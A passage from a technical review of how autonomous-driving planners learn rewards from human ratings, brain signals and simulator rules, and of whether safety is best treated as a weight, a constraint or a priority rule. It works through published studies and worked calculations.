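
They then fine-tuned it on the 479 validation scenes with human ratings. For each scene, the model produced eight drives, and a program calculated the Rater Feedback Score of each. Training made the drives that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all eight had the same score, for example because they all hit the floor of 4, training favored none of them.

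Fine-tuning on the ratings raised the test score from 7.91 to 7.99. The model would have won without it, so most of its lead came from the recorded driving. The gain is small, but it came from only 479 rated scenes. In a separate experiment, Rowe and colleagues trained on 416 of those scenes, and the score also improved on the other 63.

Another entry, AutoVLA, used distance error as its reward and improved less. Xu and colleagues conclude that a reward works best when it matches the final measure. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the reward because the two entries also used different training data and written explanations of the scenes.

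Training on the same formula that decides the ranking should raise the score even if the formula is flawed. Nobody watched Poutine's new drives to see whether they were better. The untuned model had also scored 8.12 on the validation scenes, against 8.13 for the recorded drives. At that level, the formula may not distinguish well between a careful driver and a model that stays just inside the limits.

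Poutine computes its reward with a formula instead of a neural reward model. The formula is built around three rated drives, so it works only in scenes that people have rated. A reward model trained on the same ratings could score drives in unrated scenes, but it would make errors that the planner might exploit.

### TrajHF and aggressive driving

TrajHF, the system in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025), uses human feedback in a looser sense than the title, which suggests a reward learned from people's judgments. The researchers, several of them at the carmaker Li Auto, found situations in which driving style matters by looking for moments when a human driver had taken over from the automated system, for example because it was too conservative. They labelled the key moments largely by rule and had people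 check a random sample, which produced 4,489 clips of aggressive driving.

The reward is closeness to the recorded aggressive drive. Half of it depends on the average distance from that drive over the whole run, and half on the distance at the end. Li and colleagues say they used people for the evaluation because distance errors don't reliably show whether a car overtakes. That objection also applies to their reward, since it is based on distance.

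Five professional annotators then compared drives from the original and fine-tuned models in 199 clips, without knowing which was which. They chose the drive that better matched the requested style, or called it a tie. The model fine-tuned with the reward was as good as or better than the original 75% of the time, compared with 65% for a version trained by ordinary imitation of the same clips.

The difference favours the reward, but "better or equal" is a generous measure because a model that fine-tuning had not changed would tie every time and score 100%. The researchers also picked clips in which the original model strayed furthest from the requested style, which made improvement easier.

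The annotators judged the planner's style rather than its safety. In one example, the original model stayed behind people on the road, while the fine-tuned model passed them in the oncoming lane as another vehicle approached. Li and colleagues report a high score of 94.0 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores drives by rules for safety, progress and comfort. But they did not pretrain that version on Li Auto's data, and they give no NAVSIM score for the planner after tuning it towards aggression. The study therefore shows that a small set of recordings can shift a planner's style, but it doesn't show how the shift affects safety.

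### Brain signals against side-by-side clips

In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked whether drivers' brain activity could replace explicit comparisons. They recruited 32 people to drive in a virtual-reality simulator while scalp electrodes recorded their brains' electrical activity. They analyzed data from 20 participants, excluding 12 who had motion sickness or had not engaged with the task.

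The researchers looked for the P3, a peak in brain activity about 300 to 500 milliseconds after a surprising event. The P3 was stronger when participants had to brake for the car ahead than when an automated system braked for them. A small neural network then learned to predict from images of the scene whether a strong response would follow, and was right 82% of the time. The researchers could then train a driving model without anyone wearing electrodes, by lowering its reward whenever the network predicted a strong response.

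For comparison, they also trained a reward model on human choices. Three people answered 2,000 questions about pairs of two-second clips, choosing the left clip, the right clip or "cannot tell". The labelling took about ten hours. The table shows each method's average driving score (route completion, reduced for collisions) and its spread:

| Added reward | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
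| None | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Model trained on clip comparisons | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

Each method had only five training runs. If the spreads are standard deviations across those runs, brain signals outperform comparisons by about 0.6 standard errors in both scenarios, far too little to say that either is better. The case for adding some human signal in emergency braking is stronger, but even there comparisons outperform no added reward by only about 2.6 standard errors.

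The two signals also measure different things. A strong P3 suggests that an event was surprising or demanding, not that the person disliked the driving. A driver may respond strongly to a child running into the road even if the car brakes perfectly. People who judge the clips state their preferences directly, but a two-second clip may be too short to show whether a decision turned out well.

Zhuang and colleagues set a penalty of 100 points for a collision by hand, while the predicted brain response could subtract at most 1 point per time step. They say they used the clip-based reward under identical conditions, so it presumably came with the same penalty. The basic judgment that crashes are bad therefore came from the designers, though the human signals could help the car detect danger earlier.

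### "Preferences" computed by rules

Several recent papers, including DriveDPO, use the language of human preferences for labels that a program produced. DriveDPO is named after direct preference optimisation, which trains the driving model on pairs of drives without a reward model. Training makes the chosen drive in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the model.

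Shang and colleagues built the pairs with the NAVSIM simulator, which scores each drive as

score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that are its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on drivable ground. EP measures progress, TTC time to collision, and C comfort. NC and DAC multiply the rest of the score, so a drive that gets zero on either scores zero overall.

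For each scene, the program sampled 1,024 drives from the model and selected a pair. The chosen drive had the best combination of simulator score and closeness to the recorded human drive. The rejected drive was the closest to the human's among those with a simulator score below 0.3. Training on these pairs teaches the model to avoid drives that look human but are dangerous, which is a sensible response to the weakness of distance errors.

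Training on these pairs raised the NAVSIM score from 88.8 to 90.0 out of 100. Picking the highest- and lowest-scoring drives instead gave only 89.3, so careful selection mattered. But NAVSIM's formula both labeled the training pairs and scored the results. On Bench2Drive, which tests models on whole simulated routes, the same method successfully completed only 31% of routes. That was slightly better than the other methods compared, though its comfort score of 27 was well below the 44 and 46 of two other methods.

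Chen, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a planner without human raters in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (September 2026). Instead of comparing pairs, they labeled single drives "desirable" if a reward was above −0.6 and "undesirable" if it was below −1.0, thresholds they chose by experiment. The reward again combines NAVSIM's rules with closeness to recorded driving. Fine-tuning raised the NAVSIM score from 88.3 to 89.6.

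| System | Source of the judgments | How safety entered them |
|---|---|---|
| Gen-Drive | Automatic checks, then GPT-4o | Computed for collisions and leaving the road, otherwise left to GPT-4o |
| Poutine | Waymo's trained raters | Judged by people for three drives per scene, extended to others by distance |
| TrajHF | Takeovers and recordings of aggressive drivers | No separate judgment in the reward |
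| Brain-signal model | Responses of 20 drivers | Hand-set collision penalty plus predicted brain response |
| Clip-based model | Choices of three people | Same penalty, presumably, plus people's choices |
| DriveDPO | Simulator rules and recorded driving | Computed |
| Chen and colleagues' planner | Simulator rules and recorded driving | Computed |

A program can label thousands of drives per scene and won't miss a collision it can measure, whereas some raters in the earlier studies seem to have missed collisions. But Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a predefined score can't capture every risk, and that both the rules and the simulator limit what a model can learn from it.

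Such limits matter in Waymo's rare events. Xu and colleagues note that a program needs the exact positions of other road users to calculate a collision risk, and getting these is impractical for a flock of birds. The usual rules also penalise a car for leaving the road to avoid hitting someone, although a person can see that the manoeuvre was right.

Researchers could learn more by examining the 18% of cases in which Waymo's rater score and the simulator measures selected different drives. Computing safety wherever possible would make more sense if the raters had mostly missed collisions, while asking people would make more sense if the simulator had mostly penalised sensible emergency manoeuvres.

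## Should safety be a weight, a constraint or a rule?

Once a person or a program has rated how dangerous a drive is, the planner can treat danger as one more feature and weigh it against comfort and progress, or it can reject any drive that is too dangerous, however good it is otherwise.

### The price of a crash

Suppose a crash costs w points and a quicker drive gains g points but adds a probability p of crashing. A planner that maximises a weighted sum takes the quicker drive whenever

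g > p · w

However large the safety weight w is, enough saved time will outweigh any risk. Multiplying the score by zero after a collision, as the NAVSIM benchmark does, doesn't prevent this trade-off either. A 5% chance of a collision then lowers the expected score by only 5%, and a little extra progress can make up for that.

A planner that accepted no risk would never move, so this objection is weaker than it sounds. Knox and colleagues argue that trading one real outcome against another is fine if the weights are right. A correct weight on fuel, for example, would hardly affect how often the car crashed. The harder problem is getting the crash weight even roughly right.

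### What published rewards would accept

Designers who set the weight by hand have got it badly wrong. Knox and colleagues studied ten published systems that learn to drive by trial and error in simulation. For nine of the systems, they could estimate the reward for a successful trip, for a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and for leaving the car parked. In seven of the nine, the crash earned a higher reward than staying parked.

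One of the seven reward functions, from the paper that introduced the CARLA simulator, gave the car a point for every metre of progress. According to Knox and colleagues, the penalty for total collision damage was 0.00002 points, equal to 0.02 millimetres of progress. Driving 500 metres and then crashing scored 501, while staying parked scored 0.

For the two rewards that did prefer parking, they calculated how often the car could crash before parking became the better choice. At that point,

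R(parked) = s · R(success) + (1 − s) · R(crash)

where s is the share of trips that succeed. The stricter of the two rewards came from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. A successful 40-metre trip scored −31.4, and staying parked until time ran out scored −120. A crash halfway scored about −2,342. (The paper prints −515.71, but its own formula gives −2,342, which is also the figure that fits its result.) Solving for s gives 0.962, or about 25 successful trips for every crash. The reward would therefore accept a collision every 1.02 km, and the other reward would accept one every 0.11 km.

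Knox and colleagues compared these figures with a rough estimate of the crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Even under the stricter reward, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as those drivers would be acceptable.

The result also depends on settings that seem unrelated to crashes. LeTS-Drive's parked car scored −120 because it lost one point per second for two minutes. If the time limit were four minutes, parking would score −240, and a car that crashed every 0.42 km would score no worse than a parked one under the same reward.

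These calculations rely on assumptions, such as a 1 km route where a paper gave no length, and one of the seven rewards was for a racing game. A mild crash penalty can also help during training, because a car penalized heavily for every crash may learn to stand still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error, so the study is evidence about hand-tuned weights rather than learned ones.

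### Twenty answers against a crash

Comparisons would quickly show that people prefer a parked car to a crash, but they are much less useful for measuring how strong that preference is.

Suppose 20 raters each compare a drive that ends in a crash with an otherwise identical drive that doesn't, and all 20 reject the crash. Under the choice model, the probability of this result is

(1 / (1 + exp(−w)))²⁰

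Suppose also that raters choose a quicker drive over an otherwise identical slower one 62% of the time, which makes the time gain worth 0.5. The planner will then accept a crash risk of up to 0.5/w to save that time.

| Crash weight | Probability of 20 unanimous answers | Crash risk accepted for the time gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.87 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.999 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 500,000 | 1.000 | 1 in a million |

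If weights of 5 and 10 were equally plausible beforehand, the 20 answers would raise the probability of 10 from 50% to only 53%. Both weights are absurdly low, since no reasonable passenger would accept a 5% chance of a crash to arrive slightly sooner. The answers do even less to distinguish a weight of 10 from one of 500,000.

Collecting enough answers to rule out weights that are too low is impractical. A weight of 10 would become twenty times less plausible than an enormous one only after about 66,000 unanimous answers. For a weight of 20, which still accepts a risk of 2.5%, it would take about 1.5 billion. Mistakes, by contrast, lower the estimated weight. If one of the 20 raters misses the collision and picks the wrong drive, the best-fitting weight drops to 2.9 and the accepted risk rises to 17%.

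Active learning won't help with these pairs, because all the plausible weights predict the same answer and the question is therefore rated uninformative. The result depends mostly on the prior. Under Sadigh's uniform prior, the chance that the crash weight is at least a million times as large as the weight on time is about one in 1.6 million, which practically rules out the proportions that a careful driver would need.

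### Can better questions or expert knowledge fix the weight?

Researchers could ask whether a rater would accept a 1% chance of a crash for the same time gain. With a crash weight of 10, the model predicts that raters will refuse only 40% of the time, so five refusals in a row would have a probability of about 1%. With a weight of 1,000, raters would almost always refuse. A few answers can therefore rule out implausibly low weights, which makes these questions more useful than ones about crashes that are sure to happen.

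To distinguish a weight of 1,000 from one of 500,000, the researchers would have to ask about risks of around one in 10,000 or less. A clip can't show such a risk, because the car in it either crashes or doesn't. They would have to write the risk beside the clip, and the answer would then depend on how the rater interprets the number. If a rater refuses every stated risk, the answers imply an infinite weight, and if a rater treats all tiny risks as zero, they imply a weight that is far too low.

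Raters can judge the near misses they see, but their answers give a weight for near misses, not for crashes. Suppose that weight is 2 and reflects only the fear of a crash. The crash weight should then be 2,000 if one near miss in 1,000 ends in a crash, or 200,000 if one in 100,000 does. Engineers can't learn the actual rate from the raters' answers, so they would need crash data.

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), people can say that they chose one clip because the other was unsafe. In the paper's example settings, an ordinary preference gets a training label of 0.75 and a preference based on safety gets 1. A label of 0.75 trains the reward model toward a gap of about 1.1 between the two clips' scores. No finite gap matches a label of 1, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. The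 final gap then depends on the network and the length of training, not on how bad a crash is.

The tests involved real users, but they used a car-racing game and a harder version with potholes and other cars, not road traffic. Unsafe events included driving on the grass. Users' reasons could make the car significantly safer, or make it favour the aspect of safety the user had named, though performance or other aspects of safety sometimes got worse. The results suggest that reasons help a reward model detect danger but don't solve the problem of scale.

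An expert can set a prior for the crash weight before anyone answers a question. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all outcomes in money, and cite the US Department of Transportation's 2020 figure of $11.6 million for a statistical life. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20, saving ten seconds is worth about 5.6 cents, which would justify a risk of death of about one in 210 million. If the reward function gives 0.5 points for saving those ten seconds, a death should subtract about 100 million points.

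This number is at least defensible, and people can dispute it in public. But the safety part of the reward would come almost entirely from the expert, because even thousands of unanimous answers from raters would barely move a prior centred on 100 million.

**Computed risk.** Engineers could also estimate each drive's crash risk from simulations and accident records, and add it as a feature. This would correct one error in human judgment, since the feature would be high at a dangerous intersection even if raters overlooked the danger. But raters can't see the difference between risks of one in a million and one in 100,000, so the weight learned from their answers would reflect whatever visible features happen to vary with the risk. If the riskier drives in the training set were also smoother, the system might learn to favour risk. Computed risk is therefore more useful if an expert sets its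 weight, or if the planner treats it as a limit.

### Learning a limit

Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022), in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, give the planner a known goal, such as keeping to a target speed, and use feedback to learn which drives are acceptable. The planner then solves

maximise θ · x, subject to φ · x ≤ τ

Here x lists a drive's features, θ holds the known weights for the goal, φ holds the unknown weights of the constraint, and τ is the limit.

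The usual alternative is to subtract a penalty, λ(φ · x), from the reward. In the invented example below, the limit on danger is 1:

| Drive | Progress | Danger | Score with λ = 2 | Score with λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Medium | 8 | 0.9 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| Slow | 7 | 0.2 | 6.6 | 6.4 |

With the constraint, the planner picks the medium drive, which makes the most progress within the limit. With a penalty instead, no value of λ would make it pick that drive. When λ is small, the fast drive still scores highest, and any λ large enough to rule out the fast drive also makes the slow drive score higher than the medium one. The penalty lowers a drive's score for danger even below the limit, so the car gives up progress that the constraint would have allowed.

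Lindner and colleagues compared a penalty with a constraint in three scenarios, using a version of Sadigh's driving simulator. The constraint combined leaving the road, straying from the lane, poor alignment with the road, reversing, speeding and getting too close to other cars. In the first scenario, the car had to keep to a target speed. In the second, the goal changed to pulling over to the right, but a penalty carried over from the first was so strong that the car didn't pull over. In the third, three vehicles blocked the road. The car with the penalty tried to drive between them to keep up its speed, while the car with the constraint stopped.

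The penalty needed a different λ in each scenario to keep the car within the limit. Even the smallest λ that worked gave a lower reward than the constraint did, as in the table above.

This is good evidence that a limit transfers better than a penalty when the goal or the traffic changes. But the planner used the true constraint, which the researchers had written, so the test doesn't show that a constraint learned from people transfers well. All three scenarios also used the same features on the same three-lane road. And a limit can't correct a flawed feature, such as a closeness measure that ignores speed.

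To learn a constraint, their system shows one drive at a time and asks whether it is acceptable. This provides something that comparisons can't, because a rater who considers two drives dangerous can reject both. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It estimates a range for each drive's constraint value from the answers so far.
2. It sets aside drives that are almost certainly acceptable or almost certainly not, along with any that score lower on the known goal than a drive it has already approved.
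3. It asks about the remaining drives, choosing questions that reduce its uncertainty the most.
4. It stops when no drives remain in doubt, and returns the best approved one.

The system can show unacceptable drives while it learns because they are only simulated. The drives closest to the limit are the hardest to classify. In the feedback model, the chance of an "unacceptable" answer rises linearly with the constraint value. On a scale from −1 to 1 with the limit at 0, a drive at 0.1 gets that answer only 55% of the time, and it takes about 400 answers before the excess over 50% is twice its standard error.

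The version with a mathematical guarantee needed about 100,000 answers in the driving task. With looser settings, the method needed only about 1,000 and still found the right drive in the experiments, but the guarantee no longer applied. A simulated rater gave all the answers. Real raters would be slower, and they would judge how safe a drive looks, which can be a poor guide to its crash risk.

Putting safety in a constraint also doesn't remove every trade-off. This constraint is a weighted sum, so a car that keeps perfectly to its lane is allowed to get closer to another vehicle than a car that has drifted. Lindner and colleagues suggest extending the method to several separate constraints, all of which the car would have to satisfy.

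### Preferences that can't outrank the rules

In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) start with traffic rules and let people's preferences decide only what the rules leave open. They point out that drivers sometimes prefer a rolling stop at a stop sign, which is illegal. A reward learned from such drivers could teach a car to make rolling stops too.

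Their method uses signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measurements that change over time, such as "always stay at least 2 metres from the pedestrian". A program turns the statement into a score, which here is the car's closest distance to the pedestrian minus 2 metres. The score is positive if the drive obeys the rule and negative if it doesn't, and its size shows by how much. The program scores "always" rules by the worst moment of the drive and "eventually" rules by the best. If a drive has to obey two rules, its score is the lower of the two.

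To represent preferences, the program multiplies each number by a positive weight before taking the lowest. This can't change a number's sign, so a drive that breaks a rule always scores below zero and a drive that clearly obeys them all scores above zero. The learned weights therefore can't rank a drive that breaks a rule above one that clearly obeys them all.

In this invented example, the margins show how far each drive stays within a clearance rule and a speed limit:

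| Drive | Clearance margin | Speed margin | Score with equal weights | Score with 0.3 on clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly faster, more room | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Slower, less room | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Speeding, most room | 1.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Changing the weights switches the order of the first two drives. A smaller weight on clearance makes clearance matter more, because its number is then more likely to be the lowest. The speeding drive comes last either way. If the program added the two margins instead, the speeding drive would come first with a total of 0.9, compared with 0.8 for each of the others.

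Because the score uses the worst moment, a long calm stretch can't make up for a near miss. The method can also give each moment its own weight, for example to make clearance count more as the car reaches a crossing. To learn the weights, a program tries random values or adjusts them step by step to find a set that gives the preferred drive in each comparison the higher score.

Karagulle and colleagues tested this with eight people in two simulated scenarios, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. They report that the method captured preferences about as well as existing methods, which usually led to unsafe choices. The study's design partly explains the safety result. Participants compared only drives that obeyed the rules, so the existing methods could not learn from their answers that breaking a rule is bad. The same problem could also arise in practice, because violations will be rare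 in many real datasets. The preference result is weaker evidence because it comes from only eight people.

The guarantee also doesn't rank violations by severity. Suppose every available drive breaks a rule. One passes too close to a pedestrian, with a margin of −0.2, and another is too fast, with a margin of −0.1. With a weight of 0.3 on clearance and 1 on speed, they score −0.06 and −0.1, so the program chooses the drive that passes too close to the pedestrian. The weights came from comparisons between lawful drives, and no rater judged a choice between these violations.

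Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, made the method more efficient and extended it to rankings and demonstrations. The learned weights multiply one another in nested rules, which makes their best values hard to find. They take logarithms to turn the products into sums and prune parts of the problem, so a standard optimisation program can solve it while preserving the safety guarantee. They tested the method on robot navigation and real Formula 1 data, but these tests don't show how well it would capture a passenger's preferences in traffic.

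### Rules in order of priority

A rulebook does specify which violation is worse. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed the idea at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by Aptiv, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. In their definition, drive A is at least as good as drive B if, for every rule that A breaks by more than B does, A breaks some higher-ranked rule by less.

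No drive is forbidden outright. If all the options are terrible, the car picks the least terrible one, so each rule has to measure how serious a violation is. For a collision with a person, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to the person's body. A car that can't avoid the collision would then still brake as hard as possible. A rule that only recorded whether the collision happened would give it no reason to slow down.

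The order can also be incomplete. For example, designers may leave lane keeping and clearance from obstacles unranked and leave the choice between them to local rules. Censi and colleagues prove that designers can fill in missing priorities, merge rules of equal rank or add new rules at the bottom without reversing any clear preference already in the rulebook. A country could therefore start from an international rulebook and add its own rules.

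Human judgments can supply some of the details. Censi and colleagues suggest learning the minimum clearance from an obstacle from data, so that the car adapts to the local driving culture. They argue that even malicious data can't compromise safety, because the safety rules keep the highest priority. That claim seems too strong. A planned gap of 10 centimetres obeys a rule against collisions, but it leaves no room for a sensor error or a wobbling cyclist. The learned clearance needs a lower limit, which engineers should base on crash evidence.

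Strict priority also works badly if the top rule is to minimize the probability of a crash. Almost any two drives differ slightly in risk, so a difference of one in a billion would outrank any amount of comfort or progress, and the car would probably stay parked. To prevent this, designers can treat risks below some threshold as zero. Choosing the threshold still means trading safety against time, because a higher threshold lets the car accept more risk to make faster progress.

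### When the car should break a rule

One objection to strict rules is that good drivers sometimes break them. Censi and colleagues describe a car that comes upon an obstacle too late to stop. It can hit the obstacle or cross a double solid line into an empty lane, and nearly everyone would want it to cross the line.

If the designer has made the rules against collisions and crossing the line hard constraints, the planner has no permitted drive. In temporal logic, the drive that collides and the drive that crosses the line both score below zero, and the planner chooses between them using weights learned from lawful driving. A designer could write the exception into the formula, as "stay in the lane unless something blocks it", but would have to think of it beforehand. The rulebook handles this case well because it ranks avoiding collisions above staying in the lane.

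So the objection holds against constraints that treat every traffic law as absolute, but not against a sensible order of priorities. It still partly applies to rulebooks, as the centre-line case in the crowd study showed. A fixed order gets the exceptions right only if the more important rule should always take priority, however small its violation.

A weighted sum would allow all these exceptions, which is its main advantage. But it would also allow a rolling stop whenever the time saved outweighed the penalty. Designers could combine the approaches by keeping a few limits or top-ranked rules for collisions and using learned weights for things like lane position, where a small violation is often reasonable.

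### Who writes the rules and sets the limits?

Traffic law provides only some of the rules. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) also lists local culture and consumer expectations as sources. Even legal rules need a lot of work before a program can use them, and *Behavior-Semantic Scenery Description (BSSD) of Road Networks for Automated Driving* (2022) criticises the original rulebook paper for ranking rules without representing the individual traffic rules.

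Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulations set the priorities after public debate and let developers settle the rest. One of their examples shows why engineers shouldn't decide alone. In it, the car can avoid an obstacle only by swerving and causing a crash with an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. Taken strictly, this order treats a light scrape that is the car's fault as worse than a deadly crash that isn't. A company worried about liability may accept that order, but the people in the crash might well disagree with it.

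Whoever decides should also record the reasons. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that rulebooks handle priorities while the car is driving but require explicit documentation during design. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, requires engineers to be able to trace the specification and design. A weight fitted to thousands of human judgments would be hard to justify this way, because the only reason for its value is that it matched them.

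The numerical limits matter as much as the order of the rules, and they are easier to overlook. Suppose a regulator allows a crash risk of one in a million per manoeuvre. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each making 1,000 manoeuvres a day at that limit, would have about ten crashes a day. With a limit ten times looser, it would have about 100. A rater watching a clip of a single overtaking manoeuvre could not tell which limit the car was using.
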